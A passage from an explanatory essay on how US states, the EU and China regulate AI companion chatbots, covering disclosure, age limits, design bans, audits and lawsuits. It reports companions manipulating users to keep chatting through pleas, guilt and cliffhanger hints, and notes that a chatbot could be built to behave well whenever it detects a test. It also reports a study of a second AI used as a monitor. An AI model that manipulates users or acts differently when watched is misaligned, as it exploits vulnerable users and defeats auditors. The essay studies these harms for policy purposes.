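Users of AI companions have the same two weaknesses. They often don't notice or don't mind a companion's tactics, and leaving may mean giving up their main source of comfort. A regulator can test thousands of replies and can fine a company without losing a companion. The argument from cleaner fish doesn't show that any particular law works, but it does give a reason to check whether each law helps anyone detect exploitation and whether it makes exploitation unprofitable.

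### The rules in December 2026

American states have moved first. Eleven had passed chatbot laws by June, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, and Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. These are the laws that matter most for companions:

- New York's first companion law was in effect by November 2025, as WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reported. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI and have a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.
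- California's SB 243 has similar requirements, plus extra protections for minors, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).
- California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, adds time limits for minors, alerts to parents and safety plans, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported.
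- New York's second law bans a dozen "unsafe" features in conversations with minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).
- Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 take effect on the same day, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). WashU Law lists July 1, 2027, for similar laws in Idaho and Nebraska.

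Congress has been slower to act. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages, but it does not appear to have become law. The House passed a package of child-safety measures on June 29, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called that package "toothless," and a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported.

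Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds to worries about children who rely on chatbots for companionship, according to *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (Ripon Advance, 2026). A federal law could also weaken existing protections. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws.

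The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has so far mostly gathered information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test their companions, make money from engagement and limit harm to children. These orders can help the agency detect harmful practices, but they don't forbid anything.

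The European Union and China have addressed manipulation more directly. The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, and China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025.

### Disclosure and crisis plans

The most common requirement is that companies tell users they are talking to software, but this is the weakest defense for someone who is already attached. Most companion users already know it and stay attached, just as some hosts can tell a foreign egg from their own but keep it anyway. SB 243 requires companies to keep reminding minors that they are talking to software and to suggest breaks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

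A crisis plan does more, because the company has to act whatever the user believes about the chatbot. SB 243 requires companies to detect and respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts. SB 1119 also requires them to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm from a minor. Lecher reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips.

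Like a mobbing call, an alert to parents brings others to a danger they couldn't see, which helps because families struggle to police private chats. But a teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot without confiding in anyone else, and some teenagers are in despair because of their parents. The law's effect will depend on how often alerts lead to help and how often they stop teenagers from confiding, and nobody has measured either.

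### Limits for minors

Like the time limit reed warblers seem to follow, the time limits in SB 1119 don't require anyone to recognize manipulation. But they share the problem that nobody knows where helpful use ends and harmful use begins.

The best evidence on legal time limits comes from video games. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues later analyzed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no evidence that heavy play had become less common. They couldn't separate children's accounts from adults', so a fall among children might not have shown up. China tightened the limits in 2021. Still, California shouldn't assume it will succeed where a government with unusually strong control over its internet produced no visible drop in heavy play.

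Companies have also set their own limits. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in late 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025 and began estimating users' ages from their behavior in January 2026. No independent study seems to have measured whether these steps left teenagers better off or sent them to other apps. Character.AI's cutoff would be a good test because researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost their companions, with 18-year-olds, who kept them.

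Any age limit needs a way to tell minors from adults, which can make the same two kinds of mistake that hosts make with eggs. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 10 percent of them minors, and its software flags 90 percent of the minors and 10 percent of the adults as underage. It would flag 90 minors and 90 adults. Half of the people flagged would be adults, who would then have to prove their age or accept a children's version.

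New York's second law makes the company responsible for avoiding mistakes about a user's age. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets a company offer the banned features only to users it has checked and found to be adults. The company can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Someone who refuses the check can still use the chatbot without those features, so an adult mistaken for a minor usually loses some of the chatbot's warmth rather than all access.

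Age checks also threaten privacy, especially when they connect a person's identity to their most intimate conversations. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which an outside company had handled for age appeals. New York tries to reduce this risk by requiring companies to generally delete age-check data immediately and to offer at least one method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Users cannot easily tell whether companies follow these rules.

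Age limits leave out adults. From January, a New York company may not let its AI companion plead with a 17-year-old who wants to log off, but the state's ban won't stop the company from letting it plead with a 70-year-old widower.

### Bans on manipulative design

A ban on manipulative design is like a host's first line of defense, which stops the parasite before it lays an egg. If the ban succeeds, users have no manipulative design to recognize or reject, so they avoid the failure of hosts that notice an intruder too late, or notice it and do nothing.

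New York's list for minors is the most detailed. It covers messages that suggest the chatbot is alive or has feelings, make emotional appeals, flatter the user, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or encourage secrecy or isolation. It applies to general assistants as well as companion apps. Systems for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they can't discuss anything else.

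The law clearly covers a companion's plea that it exists only for the user. It probably also covers role-play in which the companion grabs the user's arm, since that suggests a living character. It less clearly covers a hint that the companion has one more thing to tell, because the hint doesn't flatter anyone or claim any feelings. Yet that hint kept people chatting longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The law does forbid messages that optimize engagement, but only when they override the chatbot's safety guardrails. New York may therefore have banned the tactics that people already resent and left the most effective one legal.

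The state attorney general can expand the list to include other features that simulate companionship, which gives the law some of the flexibility that reed warblers have.

Vague wording could cause the opposite problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behavior begins. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot she is dreading a chemistry test, and the next day it asks whether she is still worried. That is an unprompted question about her emotions, and it also uses something personal from an earlier session, which the law separately forbids.

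The ban on using earlier confidences would prevent a companion from tailoring its pleas to what a child told it months ago. Read literally, it would also prevent the companion from taking into account that the same child mentioned hurting herself last week. The attorney general could clarify this by regulation, and should do so before January.

Washington's law is narrower and more closely targets the clearest cases of exploitation. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, it restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, which include encouraging romantic bonds and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. The rule would cover a companion telling a teenager to pay or lose the relationship, but not a kind question about a chemistry test.

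De Freitas would also restrict exploitation rather than attachment. Designers could keep a companion's constant availability, sympathy and validation, but stop it from feigning distress, appealing to guilt or trying to restrain users when they leave. Regulators could ask whether each feature supports the user or makes it harder to leave. This seems the better standard for adults, who may have good reasons to want a warm companion. The case for limiting the warmth too, as New York does, is stronger for young children, who have less experience to compare a companion with.

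Removing warmth is technically easy. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* lists features that make chatbots seem human, such as saying "um," telling personal anecdotes and expressing emotions, and says companies can remove them all. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, both groups ended in similar psychological health, which suggests that the average user wouldn't suffer much from the change. But the trial recruited people from the general public, and a lonely person who has chosen a companion might miss the warmth more.

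The EU bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions, and AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban protects adults as well as children and doesn't depend on a list. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so a hint that briefly keeps someone chatting would be unlikely to qualify.

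China's draft had a simpler rule about leaving. Companies that offer emotional companionship would have to provide an easy way out, could not obstruct users who wanted to leave, and would have to stop promptly when users asked through a button or a keyword. The final wording may differ, but the idea is worth copying because it is easy to test. A tester can say goodbye and see whether the companion continues the conversation, without having to judge whether its reply was a plea, a hint or a joke. A company could still send a notification an hour later, so the rule would need to cover notifications too.

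### Audits and automatic monitoring

SB 1119 requires companies to assess the risks to children every year and submit to an independent audit. An auditor can look for tactics that individual users miss, which avoids a weakness of hosts that judge danger by the cuckoos they happen to see.

The audit reports will be confidential, though, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Confidentiality protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid with auditors, but it also prevents parents from using the audits to choose between apps. Client fish avoid cleaners they have seen cheating, but customers can avoid manipulative apps only if someone tells them which ones they are. California could keep most of each report private and still publish a few figures, such as the share of users' goodbyes that an app answers with emotional manipulation.

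An app can pass an audit and still manipulate some users. Flourish gave no manipulative replies to the 200 goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues sent it, but an app that replies manipulatively to up to about 1.5 percent of goodbyes could produce the same result. At a million goodbyes a day, a rate of 1.5 percent would mean 15,000 manipulative replies daily.

An auditor who opens a new account also can't see what a companion writes to someone who has confided in it for six months. And a company might program its chatbot to behave well whenever it detects a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. Auditors therefore need accounts they have used for months, or real conversations that users agree to share.

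A company could also have a second AI system check every message before the user sees it. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested this on 30 conversations written by Anthropic's model Claude. In ten, the user formed a one-sided attachment to the chatbot, in ten the chatbot was merely flattering, and ten were neutral. Another copy of Claude judged each conversation five times after every message.

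The results depended on how many of the five judgments it took to block a conversation:

| Judgments needed to block | Attached users | Flattering chatbot | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 blocked | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 blocked | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Any one | 10 of 10 blocked | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Setting a monitor's strictness involves the same trade-off as a host's acceptance threshold, and the strictest monitor blocked more harmless conversations than harmful ones. The perfect score in the top row is uncertain because the test included only 20 harmless conversations, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 14 percent. At that rate, if 5 percent of real conversations were harmful, nearly three-quarters of the monitor's alarms could be wrong. Real conversations are also messier than ones a language model has written to fit a category.

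A bigger problem is that the monitor can block a conversation because of what the user says. It blocked one after the user's first message, which said that the chatbot was the only source they still trusted. That user may need help, but the chatbot hadn't yet done anything wrong, and cutting the conversation off could leave the user more alone. A monitor that checked only the chatbot's messages, for guilt-tripping and pressure to stay, would police the company instead of the customer. Either kind of monitor would still have to read private conversations, and the one in the study used about ten times as much computing as an ordinary chatbot.

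### Lawsuits and penalties

Liability is the closest legal counterpart to a client fish chasing a cleaner fish that has cheated it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states sued on October 14. The eight states allege that ChatGPT hurt children and that OpenAI deceived adults, in violation of consumer-protection laws. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that, according to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections." The states still have to prove their allegations.

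Whether penalties deter a company depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose it gains g dollars from each violation and has a probability q of paying a fine of f dollars for it. Obeying the law is then more profitable when

q × f > g.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If each manipulative message counts as a violation and earns the company $5, the maximum fine deters it as long as the state punishes more than one message in 5,000. But the law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court treated a tactic that reached 100,000 children as one violation, the maximum fine would be 25 cents per child. The attorney general can also ask a court to make the company give up the profits and destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data, which a company might fear more than the fine.

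California's SB 243 lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher, so they don't have to put a dollar value on lost sleep or a neglected friendship. The law firm Orrick warns companies that state laws of this kind could lead to class actions, in which many users with small losses sue together.

With liability, lawmakers don't have to predict a company's next tactic. But lawsuits start after someone has been hurt, so liability fails in the same way as the fairy-wren that abandons a cuckoo chick only after losing her own brood. Lawsuits can also take years, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide when the person was already in despair. And a company can go bankrupt, as Futurism reported of Character.AI in October 2026, in which case people with claims against it may recover only part of what they are owed.

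### What the rules could take away

Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans have been ineffective on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

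Newsom had a similar worry in 2025, when he vetoed a stricter bill. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conversations. Newsom thought the bill was so broad that it could amount to a total ban for minors, since no company can guarantee that a chatbot will never do this. SB 1119, which he signed a year later, requires limits and inspections instead. Even OpenAI supported it, which may mean that the law is reasonable or that it requires little of OpenAI.

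Parental controls have critics too. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) states in its title the objection of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, to another federal bill. Some parents want to read everything, and others want a 16-year-old to have some privacy. This is a good argument against making every family use the same controls, but a much weaker one against requiring companions to let users leave, because hardly any parent wants their child to feel guilty for logging off.

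In the United States, the most serious legal objection to these rules is that they restrict free expression. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks for pornography. A companion's opinions and compliments are more like video games than pornography, so New York's ban on them looks vulnerable. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The companies later settled, so no higher court reviewed that decision.

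These objections mostly apply to rules that remove the companion or its warmth. A rule against companions obstructing a user's goodbye takes away nothing users came for, and it doesn't require an age check because it can apply to everyone.

### Ways around the rules

Companies can avoid a rule by influencing how it is written. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that tech companies are trying to shape state laws to exempt some of their key products. Exempting general assistants would leave a serious gap, since far more people use ChatGPT or Gemini than Character.AI.

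Users can evade rules too. When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, Proton, which sells software that can disguise a user's location, reported that hourly sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400 percent. Someone could also download an open model and run it at home with no age check. They could then adjust it to seek a relationship, as the researchers did in the trial of warm and cold chatbots.

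A rule that a few determined teenagers evade by building their own companions can still protect other users, because most people will use whatever is easiest to install. A home-made companion may still plead with its user to stay or encourage a delusion, but no company earns more when that user stays up late, so there is less reason for anyone to design it to plead.

Subtler tactics are a bigger threat. A ban on open pleas could favor hints, cliffhangers and well-timed notifications, much as egg rejection favored cuckoo eggs that matched the hosts' own. A list of banned phrases will always lag behind new tactics, however long it gets. Regulators could instead require companies to report how long people keep chatting after they first say goodbye. In the experiment with the chatbot Jessie, every tactic lengthened that time. Some users linger because they want to, so a long delay wouldn't prove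 manipulation, but auditors could use it to decide which apps to examine first, whatever tactics those apps used.
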